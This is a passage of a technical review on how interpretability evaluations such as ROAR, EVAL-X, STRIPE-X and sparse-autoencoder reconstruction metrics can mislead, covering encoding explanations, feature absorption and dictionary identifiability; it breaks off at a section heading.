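*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; latest version at a 2026 workshop) shows that a saliency map can score better after losing information about the model. The proof uses images with two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, where the label always equals the first pixel. One model relies on the first pixel, another relies on the second, and a saliency method reports this correctly. For the second model, removing the top-ranked pixel leaves the label visible, so a retrained network reaches 100% accuracy and the correct map gets the worst possible score. If the maps are changed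 to always rank the first pixel higher, accuracy after retraining falls to chance for both models. This is the best possible score, even though the maps no longer depend on the model.

The practical version of this alteration is to blur the maps. Blurring uses nothing except the map, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the model:

$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X).$$

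Here $A$ is the original map, $\tilde{A}$ is the blurred one, $X$ is the image, $Z$ is the model and the explanation method, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Song and colleagues blurred nine kinds of map, including random and edge-detector maps, on three image datasets at three levels of removal. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such distortions. Some of the improvements were small, and the results for GradCAM, whose maps are already blurry, were inconclusive.

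This seems to happen because removing a solid region destroys more of a picture than removing scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy after losing a random half of the pixels but only 28% after losing a random rectangle of the same area. Neither choice uses information about the model. A saliency method can therefore beat random pixels in ROAR just by producing connected patches, so a fair comparison needs random patches as well.

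### Training on masked texts

Hase and colleagues instead train the model they want to explain on fragments as well as full texts. For each training text, they add a copy that keeps a random 5% to 50% of the tokens and has the same label. They call this counterfactual training. It needs only one model and, unlike ROAR, lets researchers score individual explanations.

Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. The models became much better at classifying texts with randomly removed tokens, by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of deletion method now made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the fragments had become less out-of-distribution for the models.

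The scores changed considerably, with comprehensiveness falling from 55.8 to 31.6 out of 100 for explanations found by random search on BoolQ. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to unfamiliar fragments, which make it easier to find words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to 0 or 1. That may be part of the reason, but the comparison is between two models, and Edin and colleagues' linear examples suggest another reason. Training on fragments rewards a model for using every available clue, since any clue may be the only one left. A model that spreads its reliance over many words gets a lower comprehensiveness score even if its explanation is perfect.

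The ranking of methods can also change. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, Hase and colleagues compared LIME with Anchors, which looks for a few words that almost always lead to the same prediction. They used the original sign of sufficiency, so lower scores are better. On the standard model, Anchors scored 11.9 and LIME scored 20.0. After counterfactual training, Anchors scored 31.0 and LIME scored 27.1. Each ranking could be correct for its own model, but a researcher could not use it to choose a method for the other model.

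Counterfactual training can't help explain a model that is already in use, because it produces a new one. It also uses random fragments, while the scores use fragments selected by a saliency method. Text without its most emotional words may still be unusual for a model trained only on random removals. Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the influence of the random seed is gone. The training also doesn't prevent manipulation, since a detector can still recognize a fragment and a wrapper can still replace the model's answer. EVAL-X, a related proposal, moves the masked training to a separate evaluator model, which makes it harder to say whether a score describes the original model.

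*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review with a reporting checklist, draws on Tomsett and colleagues' results to recommend using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. This would at least have exposed the reversed rankings on CIFAR-10. Agreement is harder to interpret, because many metrics delete part of the input and may share the same distortion. For example, a wrapped model would score well on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and blurring a map usually improves its scores on both ROAR and ROAD.

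## Explanations that encode the prediction and the EVAL-X score

Researchers usually compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a model that reads the whole text. Some systems instead use a selector to pick a few tokens from the text and a classifier to predict the label from those tokens alone. The selected tokens don't necessarily explain the classifier's prediction, even though they are its only input.

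Hsia and colleagues give an example in which the selected tokens predict the label without being evidence for it. A selector for film reviews picks a full stop when it classifies a review as positive and a comma when it classifies it as negative. The classifier learns that a full stop means "positive" and recovers the label every time. But nearly every review contains both punctuation marks, so neither is evidence for the label. Researchers call this encoding because the choice of tokens reveals the label, regardless of what the tokens are.

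### Why selectors learn to encode

Encoding can arise from ordinary training, as Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* Training a selector and a classifier together rewards accurate predictions and small selections, and the selector can achieve both by encoding the label in its choice of features. If the full input determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes, the best solution selects at most one feature. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and there are ten possible digits, so the selector can reserve one pixel position for each digit. L2X, a method that trains the two parts together, reached 96.0% accuracy on MNIST when its classifier received a single pixel from each image.

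Joint training can also hide an input that determines which other inputs matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the risk of death for patients with chest pain. If a blood test for troponin is abnormal, heart imaging is informative, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the relevant image. The classifier can then infer the troponin result from which image it receives, but the explanation does not show that troponin played a part.

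### How EVAL-X works

EVAL-X gives the selected inputs to a separate model, the evaluator, which has had no opportunity to learn the selector's code:

1. For each training example, keep each input with probability one half and mask the rest.
2. Train the evaluator to predict the true label from the inputs that remain.
3. Run the selector on test examples and show the evaluator only the selected inputs.
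4. Compare the evaluator's accuracy with that of the system's own classifier. A sharp drop suggests encoding.

The random masks don't depend on the input, so the masked positions carry no information about the label, and the evaluator can learn only from the unmasked values. If only a full stop is unmasked, the evaluator's prediction should therefore be close to a guess.

Jethani and colleagues designed this procedure to avoid faults in two earlier kinds of score. The first kind tests the original model on masked inputs, which are outside its training distribution. The second kind, which includes ROAR, retrains a model on the masked inputs. This brings them into the training distribution but lets the new model learn how the explanation encodes the prediction. For example, if a full stop always accompanies a positive label in the altered training set, the new model will learn to predict a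 positive label from the full stop.

On MNIST, they compared L2X with INVASE, another jointly trained method, and with their own method, REAL-X. BASE-X is a jointly trained version of REAL-X.

| Method | Accuracy of its own classifier | Accuracy of the EVAL-X evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls almost to chance. REAL-X does much better, but it trains its selector against a model that learned from random masks, just as the evaluator did, so its good score is partly expected. Two radiologists provided other evidence by ranking the four methods on whether the selected parts of 50 chest X-rays were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best.

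A single pixel is still an unusual input for the evaluator, even with random masks, because keeping each of 784 pixels with probability one half almost never leaves just one. Jethani and colleagues compared the evaluator with 2,048 models, each trained on a different subset of inputs, and found similar scores, but only on artificial data with 11 inputs. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because no single pixel could distinguish ten digits with 96% accuracy.

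### Two ways to pass the test

Hsia and colleagues built two encoding methods for the film reviews used earlier. They count an explanation as encoding if it is generated from the predicted label with no other access to the prediction model. Jethani and colleagues did not specify how large a "sharp" drop must be, so Hsia and colleagues chose 10%.

Their simpler method computes likelihood ratios from how often each token occurs in training reviews with each label. A word found in 6% of positive reviews and 1% of negative ones has a ratio of 6 for "positive". For a new review, the method selects the $k$ tokens with the highest ratios for the label the model predicted.

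The other method is to query the evaluator with the tokens of a review, one at a time, stopping if one makes the evaluator output the model's predicted label. Someone without access to the evaluator can train copies of it, since the training procedure is public and uses the same data as the original model. Hsia and colleagues trained four copies and combined their outputs by majority vote.

| Tokens selected | Evaluator accuracy, likelihood ratio | Evaluator accuracy, four copies |
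|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 84.0% |
| 10 | 83.7% | 80.0% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 83.0% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 91.0% |

The model's own accuracy was 92.5%, so EVAL-X catches the likelihood-ratio method at one token, and also at five, where the evaluator reaches 77.6%. With ten tokens, the method passes narrowly on average, but the result varied by about 5 points between evaluators trained with different random seeds, so some of them would probably have caught it. With 20 tokens, the evaluator reaches 89.4% and the method passes more clearly.

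The results for the copies are less regular. With one token, the method did not always convey the intended label, which lowered the system's accuracy to 89.0%. The evaluator's accuracy of 84.0% is close enough to that to pass. With ten tokens, the copies fail. With fifty tokens, accuracy drops by 9.5 points, which passes if "10%" means ten percentage points but fails if it means a tenth of 92.5%.

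### Whether typical words are evidence

Unlike the full stop and comma, the tokens chosen by likelihood ratio let the evaluator predict the label even though it was not trained on the selector's choices. A word like "superb" suggests a positive review however it was selected. If EVAL-X is supposed to measure whether the selected words are evidence for the label, a high score for "superb" is not obviously a mistake.

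The selected words still don't explain why the model predicted its label. Suppose two models give a review the same label, one based on comments about the acting and the other on comments about the plot. The likelihood-ratio method selects the same words for both. EVAL-X can't detect this failure because its evaluator is trained on the true labels, without using the model. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that EVAL-X doesn't measure faithfulness to the model than that it doesn't measure evidence for the label.

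Real evidence can also mislead when the selector chooses it to suit the prediction. Suppose a review praises the acting and calls the plot dull, and a model is 55% confident that the review is positive. An explanation that shows only "great" might make a reader 90% confident. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) describes this problem in methods that build an explanation for a particular class, including SHAP, LIME and GradCAM. These methods can leak that class, making it appear more likely than it is.

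### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, separate what the selected values say about the label from what the act of selecting them says. Let $y$ be the label, $v$ a set of positions in the input and $x_v$ the values at those positions. Let $E_v$ be 1 if the selector picks exactly those positions and 0 if it doesn't. An explanation method encodes if, for some share of its explanations greater than zero,

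$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a,$$

which means that $y$ and $E_v$ remain dependent when the values $a$ are known. In other words, someone who already knows the selected values would learn more about the label from being told that the selector chose them.

The full stop meets this definition because its presence provides almost no information about the label, while its selection reveals it. Words typical of a label usually meet it too. Suppose 70% of reviews with "great" in a certain position are positive, but the selector picks the word only when the model predicts "positive", and 92% of those reviews are positive. The word is both real evidence, because 70% is better than chance, and an encoding of the prediction, because its selection adds further information about the label.

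Puli and colleagues give an example based on the kind of encoding Hsia and colleagues studied. In "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", a selector can infer from "not great" that the review is negative, then select "terrible" because that word is more strongly associated with negative reviews. The selection predicts the label well but omits the words that determined it.

A method that always selects the same positions cannot encode the prediction in its selection. When an explanation doesn't encode, its predictive power comes entirely from the values it shows.

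### Which scores detect encoding

Puli and colleagues call a score a weak detector if no explanation with the best possible score encodes. They call it a strong detector if every explanation that doesn't encode scores higher than every one that does.

One test of the scores uses an artificial input with three bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If $c = 1$, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c = 0$, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. One explanation shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, but never shows $c$, much like the selector that hid the troponin result. If we know only that $a = 1$, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. Learning that the selector chose $a$ raises this probability to 0.9, so the explanation encodes the prediction.

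ROAR gives this explanation the best possible score because, once the relevant bit is removed, the other two contain no information about the label, and a retrained model can do no better than chance. ROAR is therefore not even a weak detector. Puli and colleagues find the same for FRESH, which they describe as removing the selected inputs entirely instead of masking them.

For EVAL-X they use the average logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to the true label, where 0 is perfect. The encoding explanation scores

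$$0.9\log 0.7 + 0.1\log 0.3 \approx -0.44.$$

Showing $c$ together with the relevant bit doesn't encode the prediction and gets the best possible score, −0.33. Puli and colleagues prove that the best EVAL-X score always belongs to explanations that don't encode, which makes EVAL-X a weak detector of encoding. It isn't a strong detector, because always showing $c$ alone doesn't encode either and scores only −0.69.

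The proof assumes an evaluator with exactly correct probabilities and a score based on their logarithms. It therefore doesn't contradict the results of Hsia and colleagues, who used trained evaluators and measured accuracy and AUROC, which is how often a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one. In Puli and colleagues' simulations, several encoding explanations matched the best possible score on both measures.

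Suppose an evaluator has a small error and gives "positive" a probability of 0.51 for a full stop and 0.49 for a comma. A selector that exploits this can obtain perfect agreement with its predictions, because accuracy counts a probability of 0.51 the same as a probability of 1. The logarithmic score for a correct answer would be −0.67, hardly better than the −0.69 for guessing. With larger errors, the logarithmic score fails too. Puli and colleagues construct an evaluator that is wrongly certain about two inputs of pure noise, and a selector that exploits it gets a perfect score.

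### STRIPE-X

To obtain a strong detector, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v; y \mid x_v = a)\big].$$

Here $I$ measures how much the selection reveals about the label beyond the selected values. It is zero for an explanation that doesn't encode. In the three-bit example it is about 0.10, so with $\alpha = 20$, the value used in all the experiments, the encoding explanation's score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5. With two equally common labels, an explanation that doesn't encode can't score below −0.69 if the estimates are exact, so a score below that indicates encoding.

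The test used images made of four patches. Two patches had a color, and the other two each showed a cat or a dog. If the color was blue, the upper animal determined the label, and if it was red, the lower one did. Higher is better for all three scores.

| What the explanation shows | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A color patch and the animal that determines the label | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
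| Always the lower animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that determines the label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best matches the full prediction | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A color patch chosen to signal the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

Only STRIPE-X ranks all the encoding explanations last, and this depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 10$, the explanation that shows only the deciding animal would receive half the penalty and score about −0.64, above the threshold. The proof guarantees that each encoding explanation has a large enough $\alpha$, but not that a single value works for all of them. A larger $\alpha$ also magnifies estimation errors, which probably explain why the best explanation loses 0.04 when its penalty should be zero.

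Strong detection is also a questionable goal for a ranking. Under it, an explanation that shows only irrelevant inputs must score higher than one that shows the deciding animal but leaves out the color. That order is reasonable if the score is meant to warn about hidden inputs, but less so if it is meant to pick the most informative explanation.

REAL-X, which was designed to avoid encoding, failed the new test. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch, it selected the deciding animal and left out the color on every image. The limit ruled out the explanations with the best score, so optimizing the selections against an EVAL-X-style model produced encoding. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) also formalizes the problem. It reports that existing leading methods all leak information, and proposes SUWR, a step-by-step selection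 method that is guaranteed not to.

Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to explanations written by Llama 3. They generated film reviews, each with one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. A further sentence either left the adjectives in place or told the reader to swap them. Llama 3 had to classify each review and list the words it had used to do so. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective that was. The explanations scored −2.78, well below −0.69.

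The omission is real, but the prompt may have encouraged it by telling Llama 3 both to include every word it had looked at and to select as few words as possible. The EVAL-X part of the score was −0.50, so nearly all of the low score comes from the penalty.

### Explaining the data or the model

An evaluator trained on true labels measures how well the selected inputs predict those labels. Puli and colleagues note that the same definitions can apply to a model if its predictions replace the true labels. The scores then come closer to measuring faithfulness, but a selected input can predict a model's output without having influenced it.

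Suppose the wolf-and-husky classifier uses only the snow, and in the photographs every wolf stands in snow and no husky does. Suppose also that the animal's face is always in the center. A method that always selects the center doesn't encode the prediction, and the face it selects predicts the classifier's output as well as the snow does. Both EVAL-X and STRIPE-X would give this explanation an almost perfect score, although the classifier ignores the face.

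## Sparse autoencoders with good reconstruction and wrong features

Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error on a model's activations at a given L0. But the wrong features can also give a small error with few active latents. On artificial activations with known features, SAEs sometimes find the right ones. However, a wrong dictionary can have a lower error than the right one, and SAEs with the same explained variance can differ greatly in how many features they have found.

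### A wrong dictionary with no error

Suppose the activations contain only two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, which are orthogonal unit vectors. Half of the inputs are $f_1$ alone and half are $f_1 + f_2$. The SAE has two latents and no bias, and only one latent may fire on each input. The right dictionary has the decoder directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, while a wrong one has $f_1$ and the mixture $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$.

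| Input | Right dictionary gives | Squared error | Wrong dictionary gives | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $f_1$ | 0 | $f_1$ | 0 |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | $f_1$ or $f_2$ | 1 | $f_1 + f_2$ | 0 |

The right dictionary has a mean squared error of 0.5 because it must leave out a feature on half of the inputs, while the wrong dictionary has an error of 0. Only the presence of $f_2$ varies across inputs, which gives a variance of 0.25. Explained variance is therefore 1 for the wrong dictionary and 1 − 0.5/0.25 = −1 for the right one, which is worse than the score of 0 from always predicting the average activation.

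The example is a little unfair because $f_1$ is in every input, so a bias could supply it and leave the single latent free for $f_2$. But if some inputs contain neither feature, no bias can reduce the right dictionary's error to zero, while the wrong dictionary still has zero error.

The problem arises because only one latent may fire at a time, while the inputs contain 1.5 features on average. If both latents may fire, the right dictionary also reconstructs every input perfectly. Both dictionaries then have zero reconstruction error, so the choice between them depends on the sparsity penalty.

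### Feature absorption

The penalty also favors mixing. In the example, every input that contains $f_2$ also contains $f_1$. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this a hierarchy in *A is for Absorption* (2024), with $f_1$ as the parent and $f_2$ as the child. "Starts with S" and "short" form such a pair, because the word "short" starts with S. An SAE can activate one fewer latent on that word by adding the S direction to the latent for "short" and keeping the "starts with S" latent inactive. They call this feature absorption.

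Their proof uses a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 for the degree of absorption. The parent latent has the encoder $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and the decoder direction $f_1$. The child latent has the encoder $f_2$ and the decoder direction $f_2 + \delta f_1$. On the input $f_1 + f_2$, the parent fires with strength $1 - \delta$ and the child with strength 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

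The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. But the sparsity penalty adds up the strengths, which total $2 - \delta$, so it falls from 2 without absorption to 1 with full absorption. Training therefore favors a larger $\delta$, since increasing it lowers the penalty without raising the reconstruction error. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer as it absorbs more. If its length must stay at 1, the child has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$ under full absorption, so the total falls only to 1.41, which is still lower than without absorption.

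Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four orthogonal features and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE found all of them. When one feature (the child) could fire only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child and left the two independent features intact. Weaker absorption appeared even when the child fired without its parent 5% of the time.

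They then looked for absorption in SAEs trained on Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B, using first letters because every word's first letter is known. One latent fired on most of the S words they examined but not on "short", where a latent for forms of that word fired instead. Switching off the "short" latent damaged the model's preference for S as the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. Switching it off made little difference if they first removed the S direction from it. The "short" latent had therefore absorbed the information about the first letter.

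The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, several hundred in all, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. It occurred even in TopK SAEs, which have no penalty on firing strength, presumably because silencing a parent latent frees one of the $k$ places for another latent. The measured rates probably understate the problem, since the researchers counted only cases in which the main latent was completely silent and one other latent clearly dominated.

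Someone who looked at the inputs that activate the S latent most strongly would describe it as "starts with S" and have no reason to suspect the exception. Checking its decoder direction would not reveal the exception either, because under full absorption in the proof, the parent's decoder direction is exactly right and only its encoder is wrong.

### What happens when L0 is too low

Absorption requires features that are hierarchical or nearly so. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that ordinary correlation between features is enough to cause mixing when L0 is lower than the number of truly active features.

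Their smallest experiment had five orthogonal features, each present in 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. One feature, $f_0$, was correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 found all five. The researchers then set L0 to 1.8 using BatchTopK, a version of TopK that allows fractional values because it limits the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each input. They started this SAE from the correct dictionary, but training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each took on some of $f_0$ when the correlation was positive and some of $-f_0$ when it was negative. This mixing did not occur when the features were uncorrelated.

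Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the right dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so small changes can improve it. Take an SAE without biases whose encoder and decoder use the same directions, and tilt the direction of latent $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ toward feature $j$. Let $A$ be the event that latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present, but latent $j$ doesn't make it into the top $k$. If $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the sizes of the two features, the error $\mathcal{L}$ changes at the rate

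$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A],$$

which is negative. When $A$ occurs, the tilted latent restores a little of the missing feature, and the error falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$. On other inputs the tilt can do harm, but only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, which is much smaller when $\varepsilon$ is small.

The proof doesn't fully match the experiment. The rate is negative whenever $A$ can occur, so the proof implies that latents will take on positive amounts of missing features, even if these are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The results probably differ because the SAEs in the experiment had biases. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so the latents need to correct only for inputs where that feature is more or less common than usual.

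In a larger experiment with 50 orthogonal features, 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 found all 50. At an L0 of 18, the SAE mixed some features but still had many correct latents, and at 5 every latent was affected. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training worked, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the correct dictionary limited to the same L0.

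These results undermine a standard way of presenting new SAE designs, in which researchers plot reconstruction error against L0 for several designs and prefer the one with the lowest curve. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added the correct dictionary to such a plot, they found that below the true L0 its error was higher than that of the trained SAEs. A training method that always found the correct features would therefore look worse than those SAEs in this range. Researchers can't simply ignore the range when they study a language model, because nobody knows the model's true L0.

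To estimate the true L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|,$$

where $h$ is the number of latents. Latents that have all taken on parts of the same feature point in more similar directions, which raises the score. In the two-feature example it is 0 for the right dictionary and 0.71 for the wrong one. In the artificial data it was lowest at the true L0.

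On Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near this point also did best at sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can predict a concept. Most of the openly available SAEs the researchers checked had an L0 below 100, which they consider too low. The evidence for this is indirect because $c_{\text{dec}}$ is a proxy. Its curve was sometimes nearly flat over a wide range, and the researchers trust it more for ruling out very low L0 values than for finding the best one. An SAE with a random decoder would also get a good $c_{\text{dec}}$ score, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal.

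Raising L0 may also make latents less robust to paraphrase. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often a latent that fires on a text still fires on a paraphrase. For latents that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, this rate fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as $k$ rose from 32 to 128. In their widest SAEs, reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 over the same range. With a larger $k$, more latents have nearly equal scores around the cutoff, so a small change in wording can push one out. Huang and colleagues note that some of these latents may represent the wording itself, in which case they should stop firing. The result therefore doesn't show that the larger $k$ was wrong, but it is another case where lower error accompanies less dependable latents.

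### An artificial test with 3,200 features

With the right L0, the SAEs of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found every feature. Their features were orthogonal and fewer than the dimensions of the space, whereas SAEs for language models have many times more latents than dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues therefore put 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions:

1. Draw 3,200 directions of length 1 at random.
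2. For each input, decide at random and independently which features are active, so that the average is 20.
3. Multiply each active feature by a random size close to 1 and add them up.
4. Train SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, both of which match the data.
5. For each true feature, find the highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction.

A similarity of 1 means an SAE has found the direction exactly. An even mixture of two orthogonal features has a similarity of 0.71 with each, and a random dictionary of this size would rarely exceed 0.4.

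The experiment compared four sparse autoencoder designs, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of different sizes. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

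Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its strict limit on each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. They didn't test this, and a strict limit is not obviously suited to these data. The number of active features varies from input to input, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so BatchTopK's flexible limit matches the data better.

In a second version, some features were much more common than others, as researchers have found for the latents of real SAEs. The feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in 100. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

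Common features affect reconstruction error more than rare ones because a missing feature adds error only on inputs that contain it. If two features have the same size and one is 1,000 times as common, leaving it out adds about 1,000 times as much error. With the rates used here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the variation in the data, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE could therefore miss the 1,600 rarest features and lose almost no explained variance.

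The four designs also show that explained variance doesn't reliably reflect feature recovery. If the 43% of features that TopK recovered were the most common ones, they account for almost 99% of the variation, compared with 50% to 59% for the features the other designs recovered. Yet all four had about the same explained variance. TopK must have lost some accuracy in selecting which latents should fire, while the others made up for missing features with directions that match no single feature.

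An explained variance of 0.71 is not especially high. Korznikov and colleagues' own SAEs for Gemma-2-2B reach 0.85. The score might become reliable closer to 1, but the experiment doesn't test that. The two-feature example shows that an SAE with a perfect score can still have the wrong features when L0 is too low, but L0 was right in this experiment.

### When the right dictionary is unique

A sparse dictionary is identifiable if no other dictionary explains the same data equally well with equally few active features. Dictionaries that differ only in the order or length of their features count as the same. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that without further conditions there can be many solutions, especially when there are more features than dimensions.

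One condition concerns how the features overlap. Let the columns of the matrix $D$ be the features, and suppose that two different lists of activations, $a$ and $b$, each with at most $k$ nonzero entries, give the same input. Then

$$Da = Db, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D(a - b) = 0.$$

The difference $a - b$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so some group of at most $2k$ features is linearly dependent, meaning one of them is a weighted sum of the others. The spark of $D$ is the size of the smallest such group. If the spark is greater than $2k$, two different lists can't give the same input.

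The 3,200 random features easily meet this condition. Any 100 randomly drawn directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent, so the spark is 101. The activations are therefore unique for inputs with up to 50 active features, and only about 20 were active.

SAEs have to find the dictionary as well as the activations. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that the dictionary is also unique under the spark condition if the data include enough suitable combinations of features. For $m$ features, a sufficient number of samples is

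$$N = k\binom{m}{k}^2.$$

With $m = 3{,}200$ and $k = 20$, this is roughly $10^{105}$, far more than anyone could collect. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) shows that much less varied data can be enough, and extends the results to noisy data and to dictionaries with more entries than there are features. All of its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so data that fail them may still have a unique dictionary.

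A uniqueness theorem that assumes exact reconstruction is also of little use for an SAE that leaves 30% of the variation unexplained. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that recovering activations from noisy data needs stronger conditions, such as low coherence. The coherence $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two features. A classical guarantee by Donoho and Elad covers inputs with fewer than $(1 + 1/\mu)/2$ active features. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the two most similar have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, so the guarantee covers only inputs with one active feature.

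Korznikov and colleagues consider the poor recovery unsurprising, because finding a sparse dictionary is computationally hard and the answer may not be unique. In the version with equal rates, computational difficulty seems the better explanation. TopK recovered nearly every feature, so the data contained enough information to find them, and the other designs reached worse solutions.

The encoder may be part of the problem. It computes each latent from a single weighted sum, which *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* suggests is too simple to solve the sparse coding problem even when the dictionary is known. Suppose each encoder row equals a true feature and all active features have size 1. Twenty overlapping features then add random interference with a standard deviation of about 0.45 to every reading. An active feature gives a reading around 1, but about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features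 would also give readings above 1. The encoder can't be the whole explanation, because TopK has the same kind.

Some features can't be recovered by any of these designs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that reconstruction alone can't separate two features that always occur together. If an SAE is trained only on $f_1 + f_2$, its training data contains no evidence that there are two features. In the absorption example, $f_1$ sometimes occurs alone, but the sparsity penalty still favors the wrong solution.

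The uniqueness theorem assumes the right sparsity, so it also doesn't guarantee correct features when L0 is wrong. In the two-feature example, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are orthogonal, which makes them as easy as possible to tell apart. The theorem still doesn't apply, because half of the inputs contain both features and the SAE can use only one per input.

### How far artificial data resemble a language model

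Korznikov and colleagues made their features fire independently, which real features don't do. They argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, since three of four designs already fail this one. The results on absorption and low L0 support this argument, because both problems appeared when features became dependent. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) similarly reports that SAEs in earlier studies generally found the features under favorable conditions and failed when the features formed hierarchies.

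The artificial test is probably harder than a language model in another way, though. It has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 160 active features would be one for every 14. If the feature directions were random, the interference in each reading would have a standard deviation of about 0.26 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.45 in the artificial test. Nobody knows how many features are really active in Gemma-2-2B or how they are arranged, so the 7% to 9% is not an estimate of what share of its features an SAE recovers.

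TopK also recovered features best on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, but this success may not carry over to language models either. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with partly random components scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage is an artifact of the simple artificial setting. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the scores could be close even if the fully trained SAEs had learned better features.

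All of these tests assume that activations are sums of fixed directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that existing results on when SAEs recover features depend on specific assumptions about the data, and studies what the best dictionary looks like without assuming sparse features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they didn't test nonlinear features and cite evidence that language models represent some concepts as circles. Such a concept has no single correct direction, so a recovery score based on cosine similarity could not show whether an SAE had found it.

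## Whether reconstruction and sparsity predict usefulness on tasks

Researchers can also test whether an SAE helps with a downstream task, such as detecting a concept, removing a bias or steering a model's output. Comparing SAEs with each other on these tasks shows whether those with better reconstruction also perform better, which directly tests reconstruction as a proxy metric. Researchers can separately compare SAEs with simpler methods. If the SAEs do no better, good proxy scores do not guarantee usefulness, but the scores might still rank SAEs correctly against each other.

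### What SAEBench measures

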